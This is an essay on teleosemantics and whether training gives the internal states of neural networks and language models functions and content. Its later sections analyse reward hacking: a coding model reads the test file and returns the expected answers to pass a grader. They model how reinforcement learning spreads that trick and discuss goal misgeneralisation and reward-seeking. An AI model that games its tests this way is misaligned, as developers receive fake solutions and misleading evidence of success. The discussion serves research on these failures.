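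Rofin and colleagues intervened on the training signal instead of the feature. In one task, a network read a random string of letters and then had to continue with whichever letters had most often followed "A". To do this, it had to register at each position in the random string whether the previous letter was "A", even though this didn't help predict the next letter in the string. When the researchers stopped gradients from flowing back from later positions to earlier ones, two-layer networks could not learn the task. The delayed benefit was therefore necessary for the mechanism to develop.

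They also trained small models on children's stories with the same gradient blocked. The loss was much higher, at 3.29 compared with 2.53, but probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as without the block. Most of the grammatical features in these models therefore seem to exist because they help predict the immediate next word.

Experiments like these require retraining a model, often many times, which is usually too expensive for large models. Many researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's inner structure forms, therefore work from saved checkpoints. As Rofin and colleagues recount, Curt Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that circuits for various abilities emerge after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. In 2025, Deniz Bayazit and colleagues tracked features with crosscoders, which are small networks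 trained to find features across several checkpoints at once. Such work can show when a feature appears and whether it remains after it stops being useful, but it can't by itself show that the feature persisted because of its effects.

The evidence is weaker still when only the finished model is available. Rofin and colleagues switched off features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features with an unusually large effect on later tokens often had to do with computer code. The researchers say this comparison shows what would shape those features near the end of training, but not what shaped them earlier.

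### Capacities without a history of their own

A system can also do things that no process optimised it to do. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, warns against overlooking this in research that compares networks with brains. Scientists often train a network on a task that people can do, find that its activity correlates with activity in the brain, and conclude that the two work alike because both were optimised for the task. In a well-known study from 2014, a network trained to classify objects predicted about 48 per cent of the variation in the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. But the pictures showed objects on unrelated backgrounds, and no monkey had evolved or learned to classify pictures of that kind in particular.

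Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a lightbulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. The radiator heats just as well, but it is a poor model of the bulb, which produces heat only because of how it makes light. A task can also be too narrow. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might check whether the animal is black and white. People are unlikely to use that method, because their vision also has to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

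The warning also applies to the parts of networks. Pre-training a language model uses one loss on very varied text, so hardly any ability that researchers test was trained separately. When GPT-2 small correctly completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", its name-mover heads perform the last step. This doesn't show that their function is to identify who received a drink, or even to complete sentences of that form. Such sentences were a tiny part of the training that shaped the heads, which more probably persisted because copying a name from earlier in a text is useful in many kinds of passages. To check this, we would have to find out which passages affected the heads during training.

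Elber-Dorozko admits that there is no general rule for how broadly to describe what a process optimised, but thinks that some cases are clear. In certain birds, a small brainstem circuit compares when a sound reaches each ear, and a model built to make that comparison describes the circuit well. Othello-GPT is closer to this case than to that of a large language model. Its games contain only legal moves, which depend on the board, so a representation of the board could have few functions besides helping to predict legal moves.

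## What the internal states of language models represent

Unlike Othello-GPT, a general language model trains on text about nearly everything people write about. The internal state that leads it to complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" might represent a fact about Poland, or only a fact about which words tend to go together. In teleosemantics, the answer depends on what training selected the state for, but philosophers who agree on that still disagree about which fact the state represents.

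### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer program could be about anything. He compared the program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. People can interpret the program's symbols, but then the meaning comes from those people. The same difficulty arises for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the vector grounding problem.

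Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

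Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their reply by separating five things that researchers call "grounding". A word can be tied to sensory images, to other words, to what two speakers both understand, or to entries in a database. All of these connect one representation to another, so they leave open how any of them connects to the world. *Referential grounding* is the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. On their account, a state of a network has referential grounding if:

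- it carries information about the thing, and
- a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

Carrying information is the easier condition to meet. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and a model trained on that text picks up some of that information. The model's link to the world is indirect, but people also have indirect links to many of the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because of what others have said and written. It is harder to show that training selected a state for carrying information about uranium, and not just for helping to produce likely text.

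Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's states could represent things in the same way that edge detectors in a monkey's brain represent edges, without any understanding of what an edge is. They don't claim that language models understand anything.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a language model's *proximate* function. Its *ultimate* functions are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing something accurately. Similarly, a heart's contractions serve the ultimate function of circulating blood. The text alone determines whether a model predicts the right token, but an accurate description has to match the thing described.

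*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) recognises only the proximate function. It treats fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training, as more token prediction on specialised data, and concludes that any beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens. But how a system works does not settle what its states are about. A frog's brain works only through nerve impulses, but we do not conclude that it represents only nerve impulses. The paper's account of fine-tuning also fits reinforcement learning badly, since a reward can lead a model to favour an answer that is not the most likely continuation of any text it has read.

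*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that training is a form of selection and so can give a model's internal states functions. On Shea's account of learning from feedback, training can give those states functions even if gradient descent is not a form of selection.

### Training a model to be accurate

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training, and they explain it with a simplified case. Developers show human raters pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions. For each pair, the raters choose the answer with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. The developers then train the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely while keeping the model fairly close to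 its original behaviour.

For one pair, let *q*₊ and *q*₋ be the probabilities that the original model gave to the preferred and rejected answers, and let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the probabilities that the model now gives them. The loss is

$$L = \ln\left[1 + \left(\frac{p_-/q_-}{p_+/q_+}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where *β* controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the original model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 each. The raters prefer "Canberra", and *β* is 1. Before training, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training raises "Canberra" to 0.8 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.12. Training therefore strengthens any internal state that helps the model tell capitals from other big cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state acquires the function of tracking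 which city is the capital.

The model can still get some capitals wrong, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it. On this view, training a model to be helpful or harmless creates functions of this kind too, since whether advice helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, because pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. GPT-3, for example, did better on many language tasks than earlier models that had been fine-tuned for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. This seems right, given that they attribute content to the states of quite simple animals. They also pointed out in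 2026 that fine-tuning has become more important to what models can do, so the objection is weaker than it was.

They accept an odd consequence of their view. Suppose a model that was only pre-trained ended up, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights as a model that also had preference training. The two models would give the same answers through the same computation. Yet any state that owes its content to preference training would have that content only in the second model.

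### What pre-training might select for

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training alone can sometimes give states functions that involve the world. Their reason is that people can express the same fact in many ways. Suppose a corpus mentions 200 capitals, each in the same 50 sentence patterns. A model could memorise all 10,000 sentences, but it would need much less space to store the 200 pairs of country and capital and the 50 patterns, then combine them. A low loss on text is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text well, so training should favour states that track the facts behind the different wordings.

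They find the best evidence in Othello-GPT, whose internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. They expect such states mainly in limited domains with strict rules, and do not claim that pre-training always gives a general-purpose model's states this kind of content.

This argument from economy doesn't show whether the 200 stored pairs link countries to their capitals or only link words, such as "Poland" to "Warsaw", since both would take up the same space. Othello doesn't settle the matter, because the list of moves completely determines the board. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list, and the random games could be produced without a real board. Text about Poland does not determine which city is the capital in this way. A better case would be one where the facts differ from the obvious patterns in the text and predict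 the text better. The score in football commentary that includes disallowed goals is an example.

Grindrod illustrates the doubt with a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on it could become very good at predicting the next token. So good prediction doesn't require text that refers to things, though the example doesn't show what training selects for when the text does refer.

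*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies teleosemantics and reaches a negative answer. It concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which describe how words appear together. The claim is easiest to understand for Word2Vec, a small network from 2013 that learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words from their neighbours. As Grindrod recounts, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of it implicitly encodes a measure of association between a word *w* and a neighbouring word *c*:

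$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

If "king" and "crown" appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is ln 8, or about 2.1. Word2Vec lowers its loss by encoding these values in its vectors, so it is natural to say that the vectors represent them. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk announced by Umeå University, takes Word2Vec as the starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models.

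Large language models are harder to describe as tracking only "statistics of text". They predict each token from a long passage that may never have appeared before, so a table of word pairs would not be enough. They must track something more abstract, such as who is speaking or what has already happened in a story. If these also count as "statistics of text", the phrase is too broad to exclude tracking the world.

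Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the prompt itself can be another source of functions. If a prompt gives examples that match colour words to their positions in a colour scheme, a model can often continue the pattern. Some researchers think it does this by doing something like gradient descent within its activations. If so, the activations that fit the examples would have been selected for getting colours right. But no weights change, and nothing remains after the model finishes the prompt, so any functions that arise this way have a very short history.

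### Human beliefs and borrowed links

According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuning does not give a model's states content about the world either. It redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers. The DPO loss makes this plausible because it contains four probabilities and the number *β*, but no term for whether an answer is true. The facts about Australia can affect the loss only by affecting which answer the raters prefer.

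Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, goes further and denies that this sort of training grounds anything. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so the world its detector represents also selects the detector. A language model's training selects for text that people approve of. The raters are in contact with the world, but the model receives only a number based on what they thought of its answer. On this view, the model is linked to the world only through the raters, and teleosemantics works only for creatures with their own link.

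Cojocariu compares a model's states to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which may look just like a photograph even though no particular cat was photographed. He also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their words soon take on new associations, because "outside" now means a vacuum and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

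The Mars example shows that the model's states depend on old text, but not that they lack content. A frog in a pond full of pellets keeps snapping at them, and many philosophers treat this as a standard example of misrepresentation. Cojocariu also requires a state to vary with its object in real time, as a frog's detector does when a fly comes and goes. This is too strict as a general rule, because a person's memory of a demolished house is still about the house.

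It also doesn't seem to matter that the link runs through other minds. Garson allows sexual selection to create functions even though it works through the preferences of animals such as peahens. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two ways in which meaning can depend on people. A state that means something only because people interpret it that way has no meaning of its own. But if people merely helped to cause the state to have its meaning, the meaning belongs to the state, just as a pupil's thoughts about uranium are the pupil's own even though a teacher helped to cause them.

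These replies don't remove one difference between the frog and a language model. The frog's mistakes have consequences regardless of what anyone thinks, while a model's mistakes during preference training have consequences only if a rater notices them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that people provide a language model's only access to truths about the world and can easily distort these truths.

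### A false answer that the raters believe

Suppose the raters in the earlier case believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", so DPO trains the model to answer "Sydney". The calculation is the same as before, with the two cities swapped. The table shows what each view implies about the state that now leads the model to give this answer.

| View | What the state represents | Is the state mistaken? |
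|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | That Sydney is the capital of Australia | Yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | That people believe Sydney is the capital | No |
| Cojocariu | Nothing about Australia | No, only the raters are mistaken |

Coelho Mollo and Millière have to assign the function to something more general than this particular state, such as the model's way of storing facts about capitals. They cannot say that training selected the state itself for carrying correct information, since it never carried any. Training retained the more general mechanism because it usually gave right answers, but here it has produced a wrong one. Millikan treats a false belief in much the same way, as a failure of mechanisms whose function is to produce true ones.

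Whether training retained the mechanism for matching the facts or for matching the raters' beliefs is a question about selection-for, and cases where the raters are wrong help to answer it. Suppose the raters are wrong about five of 100 questions. One model always favours the true answer, and another always favours the answer the raters believe. Each doubles the probability of its favoured answer and quarters the probability of the other. With *β* at 1, the model that follows beliefs has a loss of about 0.12 on every question. The model that follows the facts has the same loss on 95 questions but about 2.20 on the other five, for an average of 0.22. Training therefore favours the model that follows beliefs.

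This supports the ICML paper, but only where the raters share a mistake. If some raters wrongly choose "Sydney" while others make unrelated slips, the model can't predict from the question who will go wrong. It then does best by favouring the true answer, so its states have only the truth to track. Even when raters share a mistake, the most efficient way for a model to lower its loss might be to track the facts and store a few exceptions, in which case most of the mechanism would still be for tracking facts.

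Another problem for the belief view is that its reasoning seems to apply to people too. A pupil who learns from a mistaken teacher that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about the teacher. Yet the teacher's approval depended on the teacher's belief, just as the raters' choices depended on theirs. Cojocariu can answer that the pupil has other contact with the world. Children learn what "hot" means partly by getting burned, and the general abilities they develop this way may give content to thoughts about distant capitals. A model trained only on text and ratings has had no such contact.

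Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that, because a model's training is so unlike human learning, its content is partly or wholly alien and may not match any human concept. If so, all three rows of the table are too simple. The "Sydney" state might represent something like "capital according to the people whose approval counts", which people would normally separate into a fact and an opinion. If the raters' beliefs were always true, nothing in training would have separated the two.

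### Rewards that do not pass through a rater

Developers now also reward models for programs that pass their tests and for proofs that a computer accepts. A program that crashes fails its tests even if a rater believes that it works. During this training, an internal state that tracks whether a file exists or whether a loop ever stops can help the model earn rewards because it matches how things actually are in the computer.

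The link between such states and the world does not depend on raters in the way Cojocariu describes. It is also hard to see how these states could represent only human beliefs, because in many cases nobody has a belief about whether the program will stop until the computer runs it.

People still write the tests, however, and can build their mistakes into them. Suppose a programmer wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year and writes a test that requires a calendar program to accept 29 February 1900. The model then earns its reward by getting the date wrong, as it did with Sydney. But the mistake affects only what the test checks. The program must still run to pass the test, and whether it runs doesn't depend on what the programmer believes.

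Proof checking depends even less on human opinion. A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step follows by fixed rules, so it can accept a proof that no one has read, even of a result that everyone doubted. People can still make mistakes when they translate an ordinary mathematical statement into the checker's language. Cojocariu could also object that a formal proof is just more text. This objection has some force, because a state that helps to find proofs may track which strings the rules allow, much as Othello-GPT's board may be a property of the move list. Code is the better example because running a program changes something besides the text.

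These rewards do not meet all of Cojocariu's conditions for content. He requires a creature whose own survival depends on getting things right, and a model's survival doesn't depend on whether its program works. Most selected-effects theories impose a much weaker condition. On Shea's account, for instance, points earned in a laboratory are enough for content.

The rewards also cover only certain subjects. A model that has learned about files and loops by running code has not learned about Sydney by doing so. It may have acquired more general abilities, such as dropping an assumption when a result contradicts it. If it uses those abilities when it reasons about capitals, it is a little more like the pupil who has been burned. Experiments are needed to find out how far such abilities carry over to other subjects.

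Robots could supply feedback on a wider range of subjects, but a body alone does not give a model's states new content. SayCan, a 2022 system, uses a language model to break a spoken request into steps for a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that nobody trained that language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new content from the robot's movements. They are also doubtful about CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, because its training rewards only the matching. They conclude that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

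Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. They say that at least some of these systems' states persist because they help to choose actions that change the world in a certain way. Whether this is true depends on the kind of training. If training only compares the robot's movements with recorded ones, the feedback depends on the recording and not on whether the robot completed its task, such as picking up a cup.

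They also ask what has content when a language model works as an agent, with a memory, tools and perhaps other models. Suppose such a system writes "the tests failed" in a file and reads the note later. The note might get its content from the model that wrote it, or from its role in the whole system. They suggest different parts of the system may need separate accounts of content, because different histories shaped them.

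### Matching structures

A map represents a city partly because the distances on the paper match the distances on the ground. Researchers have found similar matches in language models. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues showed that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found directions in a model's activation space that order events by date. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that, on both structural and informational theories of content, there is strong evidence that models represent the world.

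Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that structural matches between internal states and the world are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. A language model's activations could also match the relations between colours only because they match how people use colour words, which itself reflects those relations. Williams argues that a match gives a state content only if the system *exploits* it. Later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

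A study by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests how later processing could respond to such a relation. When certain models answer a question about Poland's capital, some layers add a vector to the activations that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector in prompts about other countries. This often made the right capital more likely, for instance by changing "China" to "Beijing", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

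According to Williams, what counts as success for a model depends on how it was trained. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that has only been pre-trained still succeeds when it says "Warsaw", because its task is to produce likely text and most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained on human feedback fails if it gives the same answer, because its task includes telling the truth. Williams argues that pre-training favors the likeliest continuation even if it is false, whereas human feedback discourages false answers *because* they are false.

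But if raters believe a false answer, their feedback doesn't reflect that it's false either. By the test Williams applies to pre-training, the task in the Sydney case would be to match the raters' beliefs. So structural theories still face the dispute about raters if they define success by training history.

Williams also proposes an experiment that could make the dispute easier to resolve. In ordinary text, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics instead, and see which change improves performance more. If matching the real capitals helps a pre-trained model predict text, that would be evidence that the model uses facts about the world even though its task is only to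 produce likely text. For example, it might predict what somebody who knows little geography would write by starting from the right capital and then adjusting the answer.

Yida Chen and colleagues did part of such an experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that they did not test a rival match between the activations and word statistics. Chen's team also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the model had only been trained to predict text.

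### Meaning that comes from public language

Grindrod doubts that a language model's internal states have the kind of content that minds have, but argues that its sentences can still be meaningful because their words already belong to a public language.

Grindrod takes one version of this idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that the people who use a name share information about its bearer. Some of them, the producers, deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information. Others, the consumers, can use the name only because the producers' practice exists. (Millikan uses "consumer" differently, for a mechanism that responds to a signal.) Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. He drops Evans's further requirement that speakers intend to join a particular practice, so he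 needs another way to settle which meaning a model gives to an ambiguous word such as "bank".

Millikan's theory of public language requires even less of the speaker. People keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement inherits this function from earlier statements, even if nobody believes it. According to Grindrod, a model's sentences belong to the same lineage as human sentences, because training made the model sensitive to the reasons why people used those words. An ant that accidentally traces a sentence in the sand produces nothing meaningful, because the history of the words did not guide the ant.

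It is less clear where to draw the line among machines. Grindrod excludes a simple program that picks each word based only on the word before it, because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used the words. But this program passes Millikan's test for copying, because it would have written "New Yark" if people had. Grindrod therefore needs a stronger condition than copying, one that specifies how much of a word's history a system must take into account.

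On this approach, the model's output in the Sydney case is false because "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a false English sentence, whatever the raters believed and whatever is going on inside the model. This explains how a chatbot can say something false without settling what its activations represent. It can't replace a theory of those activations, because researchers who change an activation and see the answer change still want to know what that activation represented.

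### Whether teleosemantics starts too late

All these arguments concern what a model's states represent, or whether training gave them the right kind of history. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but argues that teleosemantics also needs a system that already uses its states to guide behaviour in an organised way, and that an explanation of how representations arise should cover the origin of that use.

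Neural networks are unusually good for studying this problem because researchers can watch a network begin to use a signal. In a network with random weights, some activation will correlate slightly with a feature of the input, and later weights will pass a little of that activation on to the output. Nothing yet uses the activation to represent the feature. If this weak connection happens to lower the loss, gradient descent strengthens both the activation's response to the feature and the weights that pass it on. The signal and its use therefore develop together, and no mechanism for reading the signal has to exist beforehand.

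Wu would probably reply that this produces only a statistical encoding, a state that compresses regularities in the data. For Wu, a representation must also be used in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and its failures must count as errors within the system's own organisation, not only to an outside observer. Defenders of teleosemantics can't simply assume that feedback from training provides this. But if later layers already respond to a state in a way that training retained because the state tracked something, defenders can ask what more the sensitivity Wu requires would involve. Without an answer, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a network has representations in Wu's sense.

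## When the designer's intention and the selected effect differ

If raters prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, training on their preferences can produce a model that says "Sydney", which is not what its developers wanted. When training favours something its designers did not intend, the resulting components can be judged by what the designers meant the training to produce or by what it actually favoured. One reason to give priority to the designers' intention is that they set up the process and could have chosen a different loss. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what their choice contributes.

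### Causing the selection

People who think that a designer-chosen loss gives machine functions a special status may have any of three claims in mind:

- Designers caused the selection that shaped the network.
- The functions of the network's parts consist in what the designers intended.
- These functions are less real than those of a heart.

Everyone accepts the claim about causes, but it doesn't establish either of the other two claims. A cause can start a process that continues without it, as when a fire keeps burning after the match that lit it has gone out.

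Garson draws this distinction for selection that works through minds. One example is the peacock's tail, whose function doesn't depend on anyone's current interests or values.

The word "current" allows *past* mental states to matter, as they do when a dog breeder's aims help determine which of two linked traits the breeding favoured. They matter less with a written loss, because once the training program is running, each update depends on the formula, the data and the weights, whatever the engineers are thinking. Garson's point therefore fits a written loss even better than a breeder.

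In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 on human ratings of its text when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. If a component was there because it helped produce explicit text, then helping to produce it was the component's selected-effect function, even though the researchers had intended the opposite.

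*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) formally models how people select AI agents. It represents selection by a "reward frequency", which is how often each action earns a reward in each situation. The definition doesn't include who evaluates the agent or by what criteria. In one case, people build a test environment with an automated scorer that checks only whether the agent completed its task. The reward frequency for completing the task is then 1 in every situation, including any where the builders would have disapproved of completing it.

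Besides writing the loss or reward function, designers watch training, change the reward when they dislike the results and abandon runs that go badly. These decisions are more like a breeder's choices, and they give the designers' preferences a larger part in the causal history. But an intention that never changed the loss, the data or any of these decisions adds nothing to a selected-effect function.

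The claim that machine functions are less real usually rests on the idea that they consist in intentions. Even if they did, "mind-dependent" would be more accurate than "less real". There are facts about how much money someone has, even though money depends on what people think. Functions that come from the history of training are not mind-dependent in the way that money is. An arbitrary choice of loss would not make them less real, just as fur is still for warmth even though a different climate would have given animals different traits.

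### What designers want, what the loss measures and what training reinforces

In the OpenAI accident, the reward did not measure what the researchers wanted. A reward that measures the right thing can still reinforce something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts the example of a game-playing network that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the network often ran past it.

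Their other example is a classifier that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture.

| Case | What the designers wanted | What the loss or reward measured | What training reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with the sign reversed | Text that people rate highly | The raters' scores, turned upside down | Explicit text |
| The coin game | Collecting the coin | Whether the network reached the coin | Running to the right |
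| The X-ray classifier | Detecting pneumonia | Agreement with the labels | Recognising the hospital |

A hypothetical example shows why a classifier would use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Suppose 34 per cent of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia but only 1 per cent of another's do, and each hospital supplies half of the X-rays. A classifier that gives every X-ray the average probability, 17.5 per cent, has a loss of about 0.46. One that recognises the hospital and predicts 34 or 1 per cent accordingly has a loss of about 0.35, without using any sign of disease.

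The network that runs past the coin is not doing what its designers wanted, and on the selected-effects view it is also failing to do what training selected it to do. Running to the right persisted because it led to the coin, so its function is to reach the coin, and in the altered level it fails. The frog that snaps at pellets fails in a similar way, since snapping persisted because it caught food. A selectionist and an intentional theorist can agree that something has gone wrong with the network, but they disagree about GPT-2, where the reward itself favored outputs the researchers didn't want.

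### Adversarial features

Image classifiers sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence, though the two pictures look the same to people. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. Many regarded them as flaws in the networks until 2019, when Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

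They considered a classifier with two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and defined a feature *f* as any number computed from a picture *x*. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after someone makes the worst possible small change *δ* to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

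Suppose a feature favors the correct label by 0.3 on average, but an invisible change to the picture can shift it by 0.5. In the worst case it favors the wrong label by 0.2, so it is useful but not robust. Training a network only to label ordinary pictures correctly does not penalize it for using this feature.

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary pictures slightly so that a trained network would put each one in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the picture with that category. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures still classified about 63 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would score 10 per cent. In a harder version, all the pictures from a given category received the same wrong label, so a network that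 learned from the visible objects would consistently misclassify ordinary pictures. The new network still scored about 44 per cent.

This is good evidence that sensitivity to invisible patterns is more than a side effect of training. The patterns predict the right labels for ordinary pictures, so responding to them lowers the loss. On the selected-effects view, a component that detects such a pattern therefore performs its function even in an adversarial picture. Whether it *misrepresents* anything depends on which side of the dispute about frogs is right. On Neander's approach, it correctly signals that the pattern is present, whereas on Millikan's it signals "cat", which is false if the picture shows a dog.

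An intentional theorist would ask what the designers intended. Most designers want a network that classifies pictures as people do, so relying on patterns people can't see is a fault. But a biologist who wants to predict how a protein folds might welcome a pattern that no person could have noticed.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these features may be artefacts in the laboratory sense, meaning products of how an instrument processes its input. He compares them to lens flare, which comes from light interacting with the camera. Lens flare can mislead, but an informed viewer can also use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, we should find out how a feature arises before deciding whether to rely on it or remove it. The selected-effects view allows for this, because a response that lowered the loss was useful on certain pictures, but the pattern it detects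 may belong to cats or only to the way somebody collected and stored photographs of cats.

### A model that learns to satisfy a faulty grader

Suppose developers train a model to write programs, and an automated grader gives a reward of 1 whenever a program passes its tests. A genuine attempt at the problem passes 40 per cent of the time. The model can also read the test file and write a program that just returns the expected answers, which passes 95 per cent of the time. At first, it does this in one attempt in 20.

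The average reward is then about 0.43. If training compares each attempt with the average, the mean advantage is about 0.52 for the trick and about −0.03 for genuine attempts, so training strengthens the trick.

How fast it spreads depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to predict such changes. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *π* of attempts and has a mean advantage *Ā*, measured in standard deviations of the reward, its weight grows at each step by

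$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where *κη* is a constant of the training method. Suppose that the behaviour's rewards lie *g* standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Advantages average out to zero, so *Ā* = (1 − *π*)*g*, and the growth is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)*g*. In the example, the push towards the trick is between five and six times stronger once the model uses it in half of its attempts than it was at the start.

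At *π* = 0 there is no push at all, because a behaviour that the model never produces cannot earn a reward. Such a behaviour can become more common only as a side effect of training that favours something similar. In the two-weight network, by contrast, a weight could grow from zero before it had any effect. This difference makes reinforcement learning on sampled attempts more like natural selection than supervised training is. The Beam report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, but that reinforcement learning could change the frequency dramatically. Predictions improved when they also accounted for the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

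Suppose a component finds the expected answers in the test file and passes them to the output. On the selected-effects view, it is performing its function, because it persisted by getting programs past the tests. On an intentional theory, it is malfunctioning, because the developers wanted programs that work and it helps the model avoid writing them. If the developers' intentions never covered the component, it has no function on that theory. Proponents of the two views can agree on every fact about the training. An engineer who calls the model broken is using the developers' standard, and would be wasting time looking for damage inside the network.

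### Functions that conflict

On Garson's theory, the component could have two conflicting functions, but only if it has been through two processes of selection. An unfulfilled intention would not give it a second function. Suppose the developers train the model again, this time rewarding it for admitting when a program only imitates the expected answers. The component is also useful for this, because it registers what those answers are. The first stage of training retained it because it helped get fake solutions past the grader, and the second retained it because it helped expose them.

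In Garson's own example, an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also, through selection within one person's lifetime, the function of attacking healthy tissue. Harriet Fagerberg argued in 2022 that the generalized theory therefore sets conflicting standards for a single trait, and that we should prefer the traditional theory.

Garson answers that conflicts between functions are an interesting consequence of the theory rather than a problem for it. Nobody would reject a theory of belief because it allowed one person to hold two conflicting beliefs. Garson's answer seems right, since a component can have been retained for two effects even if it can't produce both at once. Conflicts are a bigger problem for teleosemantics, because a state with two functions may have two contents, one true and one false.

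Garson also argues that the traditional theory allows conflicts. Selection can act at several levels, so it may favour sexual aggression in individual water striders, a kind of insect, while acting against it in groups. But selection against aggression in groups only makes the trait rarer and doesn't give it a second function. Garson takes a stronger example from Millikan. "Pass the salt" has the function of getting the hearer to pass the salt, but a sarcastic speaker can give it a contrary derived function. Since Millikan's theory requires copying, dropping that requirement can't be the only source of conflict.

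### Evidence that models learn to track the grader

A component can get programs past the tests without representing the grader. But a model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

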